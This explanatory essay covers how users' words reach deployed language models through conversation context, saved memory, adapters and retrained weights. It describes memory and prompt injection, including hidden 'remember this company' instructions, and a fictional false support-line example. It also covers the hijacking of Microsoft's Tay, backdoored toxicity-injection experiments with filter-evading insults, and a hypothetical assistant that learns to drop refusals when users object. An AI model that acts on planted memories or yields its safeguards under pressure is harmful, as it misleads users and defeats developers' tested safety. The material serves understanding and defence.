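# Why deployed language models stopped learning directly from users, and what personalization brings back

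## Four ways a user can change what a language model does later

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The models behind today's assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly stay the same from one message to the next, although users often assume that they learn from whatever is typed. Some early chatbots did learn in roughly that way, including Tay, which Microsoft released in 2016 and which changed as the public talked to it. A remark typed to a current assistant may still affect an answer the next day, or an answer to a stranger a year later, because companies have built other routes from a user's words to a model's later behaviour. These four routes differ a good deal in whom they affect and in how hard the effect is to undo.

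### Weights and context

A model stores what it learns in training in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early on, the model's guesses are largely random. The training software adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this over millions of sentences, until the model predicts "right", "around" and "back" as likely endings. This first phase, pre-training, uses enormous amounts of text. A second phase, fine-tuning, continues the training with smaller amounts of more carefully chosen material, so that the model answers questions instead of just continuing sentences. Fine-tuning often relies on a reward signal, which is a number, derived from ratings or user behaviour, that training tries to increase.

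OpenAI adds that models keep no copies of the text they train on. This is right in the sense that a model contains no file of sentences that someone could open and search, but a particular sentence can still survive training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes experiments in which models reproduced passages of their training data word for word.

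Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers. The weights stay fixed during inference, and what varies is the context: the text a model receives for one response, including the company's instructions, the conversation so far and any saved memories that the software loads. In symbols,

$$y = f(\theta, c)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $c$ for the context and $y$ for the answer, leaving aside some deliberate randomness. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, calls this a "stateless" function, meaning that each calculation starts afresh from whatever text arrives. A chatbot can follow a conversation because the application sends the whole transcript again with every new message. Willison had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT in order to "train" it, and who had wasted their time, since a new chat began without any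 of it.

The formula also implies that a user's words can influence a later answer only by changing $\theta$ or entering $c$.

### Online learning and batch retraining

A company can train a model on what users write in two ways. Online learning updates the model's weights continuously from the data it receives while in use. In batch retraining, the company collects data first, then trains a new version and tests it before release. Testing depends on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at one moment. Evaluators can examine the exact copy that users will get, and the company can go back to an older copy if the new one causes problems.

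The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the difference between batch retraining and online learning with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Under batch retraining, programmers accept and reject CodeBot's suggestions for months while its weights stay the same. The developers eventually train a second version on that feedback, evaluate it and release it. Under online learning, every correction changes the weights at once, and by the sixth month the programmers are working with a model that no evaluator has seen. The two methods differ in whether the developers test the updated model before release, not in speed. A company that collected data for an hour, trained, tested and released would still be doing batch retraining, though with very little time for the test.

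Users' conversations reach the weights of the large assistants through batch retraining. OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out, and it excludes business accounts by default, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. On personal accounts, the training setting is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

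### The four channels compared

Two of the four ways work through the context, and two work through the weights. The context includes the current conversation and may include persistent memory, which is text or data that an assistant saves outside the weights and loads into the context of later conversations. The weights include the shared weights, which serve everyone, and may include an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that is trained for one user, team or task and that an operator adds to the shared model.

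| Channel | Who is affected | How long the effect lasts | How to find and remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The person in that chat | Until the chat ends or the text drops out of the context | Read the transcript; start a new chat |
| Persistent memory | The account's owner, or everyone who shares the memory | Until someone deletes or overwrites the note | Inspect the saved notes; delete the note and its sources |
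| Adapter | Everyone whose requests pass through the adapter | Until the operator retrains or unloads it | Check training records and test answers; unload or retrain |
| Shared weights | Every user of the model | Until a corrected version replaces it | Test answers; retrain without the data, or try to cancel its influence |

Suppose a user tells a language model that Larkfen Helpdesk is the official support line for Tarnsby Bank (both names are fictional). Larkfen has no connection to the bank, but whoever runs it wants the bank's customers to call. What has to happen before a later answer repeats the claim?

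The user's sentence changes very little within the current conversation. It is already in the transcript, so if the user goes on to ask how to reach Tarnsby Bank, the model may well answer with Larkfen. It may instead give the bank's real number if its weights hold that number from pre-training, because the weights then conflict with the context. Nobody outside the chat sees the answer. The effect can even wear off before the chat is over, since a model can take in only so much text at once and the earliest messages of a very long conversation no longer fit.

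Persistent memory involves more steps. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the passage from one session to another into four stages, and the claim about the bank has to get through all of them. The sentence reaches the assistant (injection), which saves it as a note, perhaps reworded (persistence). Weeks later, when the user asks about a lost bank card, the software has to load that note (incorporation), or it will have no effect. Finally, the model uses the note in its answer (activation).

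The account's owner is still the one who gets the wrong answer, and few people want to deceive their own assistant, so the danger comes from other people's text. An assistant that reads web pages and emails for a user can save notes from those as well. Microsoft (2026) found companies attempting nearly what Larkfen would want. They had hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, so that clicking one would send the visitor's own assistant a request to remember the company as a trusted source.

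A saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. To remove the information, the user has to delete both, along with any file or connected email that repeats it. Finding it can be even harder, because ChatGPT's memory summary is high-level and may omit details, and the list of sources under an answer may not include every factor that shaped the answer.

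In the adapter case, the user works for a firm that trains an adapter on its staff's chats. The error carries over only if the firm includes this conversation in the training examples and the training shifts the adapter's extra weights enough to make Larkfen a likely answer to questions about the bank. The model can then give that answer even when nothing in the context mentions Larkfen, including to colleagues who never saw the original chat. Nobody can search the adapter for the sentence that caused the error, but the firm can search its training records, if it kept them, or ask the model questions about banks and check the answers. Unloading the adapter reliably restores the shared model to its earlier state, which removes the error along with anything useful the adapter had added.

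Changing the shared weights takes the most steps. The provider has to keep the conversation and have permission to train on it, and its filters have to let the claim through. Training then has to move the weights toward Larkfen despite all the pages that give the bank's real number, and the tests before release have to miss the error. A single user's sentence will probably fail at one of these steps. An organised group has better chances, and it can use ratings as well as text. If hundreds of accounts approve answers that name Larkfen, and the provider turns approval into a reward signal, training will favour those answers. OpenAI also warns in its guide to data controls that rating a ChatGPT response thumbs-up or thumbs-down may send the entire conversation to training, even when the user has opted out.

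If the claim does get through, the model may repeat it to anyone who asks about Tarnsby Bank, and the user who typed it cannot take it back. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that turning the training setting off keeps a user's chats out of future training runs but does not remove them from models already trained or runs already under way. Deleting a conversation has a similar limit, since Anthropic promises only that it will not go into future training. The provider has two options, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as machine unlearning. It can retrain without the data, from scratch or from a suitable checkpoint, which is expensive. Or it can alter the existing weights to cancel the data's influence, which costs less but gives weaker guarantees.

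Information can also pass from one channel to another. On personal accounts with the training setting on, OpenAI may use remembered information as well as chats to improve its models. Memory and training have separate switches, so if a user discovers the Larkfen note and turns memory off, the conversation could still be used to train the next model.

### Names for the attacks

Each channel adds to a system's attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can influence it. Security researchers use several overlapping names for attacks through these channels, which are easiest to tell apart by where the hostile content is located.

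Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The examples start as text in a dataset, and after training their effect persists in the weights of either an adapter or the model everyone shares. Data poisoning can create a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a model might give Tarnsby Bank's correct number in every ordinary test and name Larkfen only when the question contains an odd phrase the attacker picked in advance.

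In prompt injection, a model wrongly follows text in its context, such as part of a document, web page or message, as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database.

Memory injection means causing an assistant to save false or hostile content in persistent memory. Many researchers call it memory poisoning, a name easily confused with data poisoning, although memory injection involves no training. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory injection, which needs only one successful write, from prompt injection, which must be in the context every time it is to work.

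An attack can be both a prompt injection and a memory injection, because the first term describes how the content got in and the second describes where it ended up. MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists prompt injection as a way of planting memories. The hidden instructions behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons fit both terms. MITRE's broader entry, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, groups attacks on the current thread with attacks on saved memory, which makes sense because both act through $c$.

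The sentence about Tarnsby Bank, however, could become a false memory without any prompt injection. It contains no instruction, only a statement that looks worth saving. Dash and colleagues treat fabricated facts of this kind as a separate class of attack that is hard to detect, because a filter that looks for commands will find none. Provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and who supplied it, would help. A note about the bank's support line reads the same whether it came from the bank's website or a stranger's email, and Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for telling the two apart.

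### Has a model that rereads its notes learned?

One case is hard to classify as either weights or context. A model with fixed weights could add to a file of notes after every session and receive all or part of the file at the start of the next. After a year, the file could be thousands of lines long, and the assistant could handle its user's work far better than on the first day.

In one common usage, a model that reads saved notes has learned nothing. The University of Sydney (2025) distinguishes "training-time learning" from "run-time learning" and credits systems such as ChatGPT with only the first. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative agrees that reading a saved note amounts to looking something up. But it describes continual learning as a model updating its behaviour over time as it encounters new observations, without retraining from scratch. A year of notes fits that description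 quite well, and only the further condition that the weights must change rules it out. Dash and colleagues describe agents (assistants that carry out tasks with software tools) that become more effective with use because of what they save. Some of what they save is sequences of steps to load and carry out when a similar task comes up, which would count as skills in a person.

The notation in *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, brings out how close the two cases are:

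$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ is the record of that session, and $U$ is the software's procedure for updating the memory. Before each session, a retrieval step $\rho$ uses the new request $x_t$ to select what goes into the context. If $\theta$ replaces $M$, the left-hand equation describes online learning, in which experience changes a stored state that carries forward.

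It is probably most accurate to say that the system has learned but the model has not, where "system" means the model, the file and the software that connects them. Deleting the file restores the behaviour of the first day. Giving the file to a different model transfers much of the adaptation, while copying the weights alone transfers none of it. A person can read the notes and delete a single line, which nobody can do with weights. A note affects only the answers for which the software loads it, whereas the weights affect every answer. The growing file is like any other persistent memory in who it affects, how long the effect lasts and how to remove it.

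However, fixed weights do not guarantee that a model will behave as it did in testing once saved notes are in its context. The Initiative reasons that an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next update. That is true of the function $f$ and the weights $\theta$, but evaluators who tested the model with an empty file have not tested it with a year of notes in the context. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of the software-security organisation's entry on memory poisoning, argues that saved context deserves the same scrutiny as credentials because a memory file can influence future decisions. If one line among those thousands names Larkfen Helpdesk, the model may give the user the wrong number even though its weights have not changed since it passed every test.

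## Tay and other chatbots that learned from the public

Chatbots learned from the public well before large language models existed. Some of the earliest saved text and reused it, much like the assistant with the growing file of notes. In 1997 the British programmer Rollo Carpenter put a chatbot called Jabberwacky on the web, which built its replies from what people had typed to it. Its successor, Cleverbot, released in 2008, works in much the same way.

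### Replies borrowed from strangers

Cleverbot replies with things people have typed to it, rather than answers written in advance. When a message arrives, the software searches its saved conversations for the same phrase or keywords, and compares the whole conversation so far with the saved ones. It then looks for a time when Cleverbot said something similar to a person, and sends back that person's reply. For example, if Cleverbot asks a visitor about pets and the visitor types "I have two cats", the software saves the exchange and may give the same answer when another visitor asks Cleverbot about its pets.

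Before 1997 the program had talked only with Carpenter and a few associates, in several thousand conversations. On the web it had more than 150 million, and at one stage Cleverbot was collecting four to seven million interactions a day. It drew its replies from about 279 million of these interactions, or 3 or 4% of those it had saved. The borrowed replies could be convincing. In a test at an Indian festival in 2011, voters rated Cleverbot 59.3% human and the human participants 63.3%.

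Cleverbot's store of text is closest to persistent memory, except that all users share it. Cleverbot can repeat one visitor's insult to any stranger whose message matches. This doesn't require an exploit, because the program works by repeating what people type. In principle, the damage is easy to repair, because the operator can find the line and delete it.

One hostile user may be enough to make a small chatbot produce racist output. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reproduces a developer's story, from an online forum, about a chatbot that "went casually racist" a day or two after its release. The developer used the logs to trace the racism to one particularly hateful user. The developer left the bot running, and the racism became rarer as it learned more words, but it still occasionally said something racist months later.

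### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released a chatbot called Xiaoice in China in 2014, and some 40 million people were using it by March 2016, according to *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the apology Microsoft published after Tay failed. Xiaoice's success gave the company reason to expect a friendlier reception than Tay received. Tay was an attempt to repeat that success with 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States. Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team built Tay, which launched on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016.

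Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. Microsoft therefore planned from the beginning for Tay to personalize its speech as well as learn from the public.

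Microsoft had prepared for some abuse by building filters, running user studies and stress-testing the bot. On certain sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police, Tay gave safe, canned answers. Users of the anonymous forum 4chan started a thread about Tay at 11:00 that morning and spent hours provoking it. Exploring Possibility Space, which examined the threads and tweets, found that this produced plenty of laughs but did not corrupt the bot. At about 16:50, a Twitter user stumbled on the command "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever came next, and five minutes later there were instructions on 4chan.

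Anyone could now make a Microsoft account say what they wanted. The company began deleting the worst tweets and suspended the account within 16 hours of the launch. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, an average of at least 100 a minute.

On 25 March, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited "a vulnerability in Tay", which he did not describe in the apology, and admitted to a critical oversight in preparing for that specific attack. He added that Microsoft would bring Tay back only once it was more confident that it could anticipate malicious intent.

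Five days later, on 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test. It posted about smoking cannabis and then got stuck in a loop, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. The tweets mentioned Tay's own username, so they filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took the bot offline again and made the account private.

Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016 with much tighter restrictions. Zo refused to discuss the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, whatever the user's tone, but it would discuss Christianity, and critics objected to the bias. Despite the restrictions, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter in 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, that the Qur'an was violent. Microsoft withdrew Zo from one service after another during 2019.

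Commentators often compare Tay with Xiaoice, which some called the "nicer" or "kinder" chatbot, as Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts. The two bots had different languages, audiences and legal surroundings, and Microsoft has not published enough about either to show how similar they were internally, so the comparison does not show that American Twitter users were the problem. Contact with a public social network cannot be the whole explanation, because Xiaoice also talked to people through one, Weibo. Xiaoice got into trouble too in 2017, when it went offline on one platform after a political misstep, and it afterwards avoided politically sensitive terms.

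### Did Tay learn, or only repeat?

In the usual telling, Twitter users taught Tay to be racist. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes a bot that used people's responses to refine its conversational model. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as "Tay Poisoning" and identifies the attackers as 4chan users. In its account, Tay used conversations as training data, the attackers used "repeat after me" to fill that data with racist language, and Tay then learned to produce such language unprompted, even to innocent users.

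The command to repeat text is well documented, but it is uncertain whether Microsoft's software trained on the repeated text before the shutdown. If it did, the attackers changed the weights $\theta$, which could have affected Tay's replies to people who had never interacted with a troll. Otherwise, the attackers acted only through the context $c$, and each command produced one bad tweet.

The best evidence that Tay merely repeated users' text comes from *Exploring Possibility Space*, which at first called the incident poisoning, on the theory that text entered through the command became material for later tweets. It withdrew the claim after a search turned up no case of this. Tay seemed to repeat the text only directly after the command, and trolls shared pictures of the result that did not always show what had come before. *Exploring Possibility Space* guessed that programmers had left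 the command in from an early stage of development. A Microsoft spokesperson's statement in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* also suggests repetition, since it blamed users for abusing Tay's "commenting skills" and did not mention training data. However, one outsider did the search, without access to the code and while Microsoft was deleting tweets.

The other reading relies on tweets that did not repeat a user's words. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". Another tweet, with no command before it, linked the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler and atheism. These tweets show that Tay could produce offensive sentences by itself, but it could have done so without learning anything that day. Microsoft had trained Tay on public data before the launch, and some critics thought it had filtered that data badly. Earlier messages in a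 conversation could also have led Tay to give an offensive reply. Observers suspected that Microsoft's staff had stepped in on some replies, because Tay condemned Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, several times in almost identical words.

MITRE ATLAS names Microsoft, which would know how Tay worked, as the reporter of the case. But the entry cites only two incident databases, a magazine article and Lee's apology, and Lee never says in the apology that Tay trained on the hostile tweets. He wrote that Microsoft expected the AI to get better through more interaction, which would be true of either a bot that updated itself every minute or one that engineers planned to retrain a month later.

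Poisoning is therefore a plausible explanation for Tay's behavior, but the public evidence does not establish it. A system built to learn from such conversations would probably have absorbed some of them eventually, though the public does not know how much Tay's model changed in those 16 hours. It is clear from the tweets that users hijacked Tay's output, which would have worked just as well on a bot that never learned anything.

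### BlenderBot 3 and its public

In August 2022 Meta tried again to improve a chatbot through conversations with the public, using a slower method. BlenderBot 3 was a language model with 175 billion weights that could search the internet and keep a long-term memory of its users. Adults in the United States could talk to it on a public website. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) named Tay as an example of what adversarial users can do, and explained in a footnote that the model would be trained "in successive large batches" rather than continuously during conversations.

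Users of BlenderBot 3 could click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each message, give a reason for disliking it, or explain the problem in the chat. Before starting, they had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose, but this made little difference. Some of the chatbot's replies were antisemitic, and Meyer (2022) wrote in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* that it "got offensive pretty much as soon as it was made available".

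BlenderBot 3's weights did not change between its launch and the complaints, so its users could not have taught the shared model to be offensive. A chatbot can learn enough from its original training to embarrass its owner within days of release, so early bad behaviour is poor evidence of poisoning, including in Tay's case.

Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) defended the experiment, reporting 70,000 conversations in the first few days. A quarter of participants gave feedback, on 260,000 of the bot's messages in total, and flagged 0.11% of those messages, nearly 300, as inappropriate. That figure probably understates the share of offensive replies, since people who have provoked a bot into an outrageous answer may not want to report it.

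*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, by Xu, Ju and colleagues, gives the fuller results. Meta collected and released more than 353,000 conversations from people who had agreed to share them, with over 155,000 pieces of feedback, and paid workers to help judge their quality. About 70% of participants chatted normally, while the other 30% sent toxic messages or tried to trick BlenderBot 3. The bot gave inappropriate replies 0.6% of the time in the normal conversations and 2.4% of the time in the adversarial ones.

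Meta then trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on this material, making replies that people had judged good more likely and bad ones less likely, and using methods to avoid learning from trolls. Evaluators rated 94.4% of its responses as good, compared with 85.3% for the old version, and it was also safer in difficult conversations. So a model could improve by learning from a public in which nearly a third of the participants misbehaved, provided that people sorted the material first. It is harder to say whether this would have worked against users who were deliberately trying to corrupt the next version, because many of those who misbehaved may only have wanted an immediate shocking reply.

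### Automated trolls in the laboratory

In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (ACSAC 2023), Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues tested deliberate attempts to make chatbots toxic. They count Tay as a real case of such an attack, but say it left limited technical information about how the attack works, so they built one under controlled conditions.

Their chatbots learned by batch retraining on transcripts of their own conversations. Each training example pairs a context $c$, the last three turns of a conversation, with a response $r$, whatever the user said next. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

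$$\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log M_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

where $M_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each piece $r_t$ of the response, given the context and the pieces before it. Put simply, the model becomes more likely to say what the user said in that situation. The bot's own turns never serve as responses, because training on them would reinforce its mistakes. This sensible precaution has an awkward result, which is that everything the model learns to say is something a user typed.

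An attacker who controls only the user's side of the conversation can exploit a model that is retrained on its conversations. If the attacker answers a polite remark with an insult, retraining makes the model more likely to answer polite remarks with insults. If the insults continue, they also fill the context, and the model learns to answer abuse with abuse. To plant a backdoor, the attacker writes a harmless sentence containing a trigger word, lets the model respond, and then writes the insult.

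Weeks and colleagues attacked two small chatbots. One was BART, a model with 140 million weights that they had fine-tuned on everyday dialogues. The other was a 400-million-weight version of BlenderBot 3's ancestor, the original BlenderBot, which its makers had trained to show empathy, personality and knowledge. Other chatbots played the ordinary users because exposing real people to the experiment would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Each target took part in 24,000 conversations of ten turns, and the researchers repeated the retraining five times on random halves of the resulting examples.

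An automated malicious user joined between 1% and 40% of the conversations (the injection rate). Its insults came from a collection of abusive tweets, a chatbot that the researchers had trained on toxic Reddit comments, or GPT-J, an existing language model that they had prompted to be rude. The two chatbot sources mostly did more damage than the tweets, probably because their insults fitted the conversation.

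The table gives the percentage of replies that were toxic after retraining, with insults from the Reddit-trained chatbot.

| Message to the retrained chatbot | Target | No attack | 1% injected | 10% injected | 30% injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | BART | 0 | 0.12 | 3.42 | 21.98 |
| Polite | BlenderBot | 0.04 | 0.20 | 2.66 | 7.60 |
| Toxic | BART | 0.64 | 9.58 | 37.80 | 60.52 |
| Toxic | BlenderBot | 0.58 | 4.64 | 24.38 | 40.06 |
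| Polite, with backdoor trigger | BART | – | 0.10 | 74.82 | 89.62 |
| Polite, with backdoor trigger | BlenderBot | – | 0.34 | 6.48 | 2.18 |

At an injection rate of 1%, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to polite users about one time in 800 and to abusive users nearly one time in ten. A lightly poisoned chatbot therefore looks much worse to the people provoking it than to everyone else, which is another reason to be careful about treating trolls' screenshots as evidence.

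BlenderBot resisted better, and the researchers suspect that its training in empathy and similar traits helped. But when they switched to a source of more repetitive insults, the backdoor in BlenderBot worked 70.58% of the time at a 10% injection rate and 99.50% at 30%. However, an operator can spot repetitive insults more easily.

An injection rate of 30% is plausible, since it matches the share of BlenderBot 3's participants who behaved badly. But the comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger. In the attacks without a trigger, the automated user was toxic in every turn, while the adversarial people who talked to BlenderBot 3 wrote high-quality messages 45% of the time.

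All the defences in the study relied on a classifier, a program that detects toxic text. The operator could remove toxic examples before training, using either the researchers' own classifier or Perspective API, a widely used moderation service. A two-stage version also filtered the finished chatbot's output by generating 20 possible replies and discarding the toxic ones. Attribute conditioning kept the toxic examples but labelled them, so that the operator could later request non-toxic replies.

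Weeks and colleagues then let the attacker adapt. The malicious user passed each insult through a tool that swapped words for synonyms until a publicly available classifier no longer recognised it as toxic. For the BART chatbot, at an injection rate of 30%, toxic messages drew toxic replies at these rates:

| Defence | Ordinary insults | Disguised insults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.52% | 56.80% |
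| Filter before training, own classifier | 5.86% | 36.72% |
| Filter before training, Perspective API | 10.86% | 31.00% |
| Filter before training and on output | 5.42% | 18.24% |
| Attribute conditioning | 6.62% | 33.52% |

The attacker lost very little by disguising the insults, as the first row shows, and the disguise undid much of the benefit of every filter. Filtering at both stages held up best. Backdoors were easier to stop, because a filter that catches most of the insults breaks the link between the trigger and the abuse. But with disguised insults, the backdoor in the BART chatbot worked 46.56% of the time after filtering before training, and 13.38% of the time after filtering at both stages.

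A less skilled attacker could also exploit weaknesses in the classifiers. At its recommended setting, Perspective API caught only 17.3% of the toxic examples, so the researchers had to make it stricter. Operators also rarely know in advance which kind of abuse they will face, and a classifier trained on one kind can miss others. When the researchers trained a classifier only on insults, the share of the attack on BlenderBot that it caught fell from 95.76% to 59.76%.

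The experiment examined conversations but not accounts, so it left out one obvious safeguard. An operator might have noticed that the same few users were behind all the insults. The target models were also tiny by present standards. *Optimus* (2025) later added toxic examples directly to the fine-tuning data for LLaMA-2-Chat, a larger model that had already undergone safety training, and used the same measure of toxicity.

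Toxicity is also relatively easy to filter because it usually shows in the wording, whereas a false claim like the one about Larkfen Helpdesk can be polite.

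## Why companies train first and deploy a fixed model

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their weights fixed while people talk to them. A popular explanation is that hostile users corrupted Tay by teaching it, which led developers to conclude that live learning was too dangerous. Developers have commented publicly on Tay's corruption and the lessons they took from it, but the link to today's assistants is only an inference.

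### What developers learned from Tay

Microsoft has described Tay's failure in several ways. Its first statement linked the inappropriate replies to Tay's learning (Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*), while its spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's commenting skills. Six months later, chief executive Satya Nadella told Quartz that AI systems must withstand a "corpus attack", in which someone pollutes the data a system learns from. Microsoft's later web page *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* calls the attack on Tay an early example of data poisoning.

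Nadella and Microsoft's security staff were better placed than outsiders to know what had happened, so their remarks make it somewhat more likely that poisoning occurred. But the remarks do not settle the question, because Nadella was talking about what future systems should resist. The uncertainty matters less for the rest of the argument, because developers could have become afraid of poisoning even if it had not happened in this case.

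In *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020), Facebook's AI researchers recalled that trolls had assumed their messages were training one of the company's bots live, as they believed others had trained Tay. The researchers concluded that there were "significant risks in online learning". They still wanted their bots to keep learning, arguing that people are good at getting around filters, so a bot that cannot adapt will fall behind its abusers. Two years later, the company chose batch retraining for BlenderBot 3, but Shuster and colleagues gave no reason in the footnote announcing this.

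Microsoft drew a broader lesson from Tay. At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, Nadella said that Tay had influenced the company's design principles and that the company needed to foresee such attacks (Shepherd, *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*). Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, said in 2023 that the reaction had been that Microsoft had to get serious about safety and ethics, not that "we should never do this again" (Mollman, 2023, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*).

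Microsoft's security guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), told reviewers to ask whether a product trains on user-supplied input, how the team checks that input, and how it handles "properly formatted but overtly biased data, such as from trolls". A writer on the Shostack + Friends Blog, which covers software security, found the questions about harm to customers "very Tay-focused". The guidance's questions are meant to make learning from users safer in products that continue to do it.

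Tay probably strengthened a preference that developers already had, but none of this shows that it led the makers of today's assistants to keep their models' weights fixed. Researchers had generally trained neural networks on fixed datasets since long before 2016, for reasons unrelated to trolls, and companies would have good reasons to separate training from use even if Tay had never existed.

### A test covers only one checkpoint

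The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual life of a large language model as a cycle of four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means the developers stop changing the weights, so people use the same weights $\theta_0$ that the evaluators tested. With online learning, the weights soon change to $\theta_1$, then $\theta_2$, and the test results gradually go out of date.

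CodeBot, the Initiative's imaginary coding assistant, passes its safety tests before release. It refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. Then it starts learning from its users. Some are security researchers with legitimate reasons to discuss vulnerabilities, and learning from them unintentionally makes CodeBot better at exploiting those vulnerabilities. Other users, many with honest reasons for asking, object when it refuses a request. If the updates favour responses that satisfy users, CodeBot gradually learns to give in when someone objects. A malicious user can then get help by objecting, even though no one has attacked the training.

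CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it cannot show how quickly a real model would drift. But whatever the speed, developers cannot tell how much of an old test result still holds unless they can bound how far the weights have moved.

Companies could repeat the tests after every update, but thorough testing is expensive. A model that learns from all its interactions may also learn from the tests, and get better at passing them without becoming safer. The Initiative suggests requiring a new evaluation whenever a model differs from the tested version by more than a set amount, and keeping detailed logs of what the model learned, but acknowledges that nobody has fully developed either idea.

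The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for aligning a model (making it behave as its developers intend) also assume a single static base model. Developers can currently make safety training the last change to the weights before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from a series on language-model agents, calls this the "last-mover advantage". With online learning, developers would lose that advantage because what the model encountered in use would keep changing its weights after release.

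The essay gives data filtering as an example. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the pre-training data, but a model that keeps learning could acquire it from users. An attacker could also supply harmful examples one at a time. These would be harder to notice than in an ordinary fine-tuning service, where a filter can examine the customer's whole dataset at once.

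### New training can damage old skills

Early neural network researchers noticed that training a network on a new task could badly damage its performance on earlier ones, a problem they called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. According to the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, this is why they generally trained networks on a constant or evenly mixed body of data instead of one task after another.

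The cause is that old and new skills share the same weights. Let $L_{\text{new}}$ measure the model's error on new examples and $L_{\text{old}}$ its error on old ones. In its simplest form, a training step changes the weights to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

where $\nabla L_{\text{new}}$ is the direction in which the new error rises fastest and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The old examples do not appear in this formula. For a small step, the effect on them is approximately

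$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

If the old and new examples pull the weights in similar directions, the product at the end is positive and the old error falls too. If the directions oppose each other, the product is negative and the model gets worse at the old task. One step like this does little harm, but a live model might take millions.

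Safety training is just as vulnerable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the weights that make a model refuse dangerous requests are not separate from those that make it useful. A firm could weaken CodeBot's refusals even if it trained the model only on the firm's own programming conventions.

The standard remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, so that training has to keep the error low on both. This is easy in batch retraining, because the developers have the whole dataset and can choose the proportions. They don't control the order or mix of live conversations, which might bring thousands of questions about tax one week and about football the next. An online learner could replay old examples between conversations, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of daily training in the assistant's intended character.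 These measures might work, but developers would still have to check whether they had.

Batch retraining can also make a model worse at some tasks. In July 2023 OpenAI conceded that an updated GPT-4 might perform worse on some tasks even though most measures had improved, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Outside researchers could only speculate about the cause. The change also inconvenienced people who had built their work around the earlier behaviour. But a company that releases separate versions can at least compare them before the switch and let customers stay with the old one for a while.

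### One model for everyone

Fixed weights also make a model cheaper to run. Willison quotes Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, as saying that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same Claude model file, which doesn't change after loading. Any of these servers can therefore handle a request from any user.

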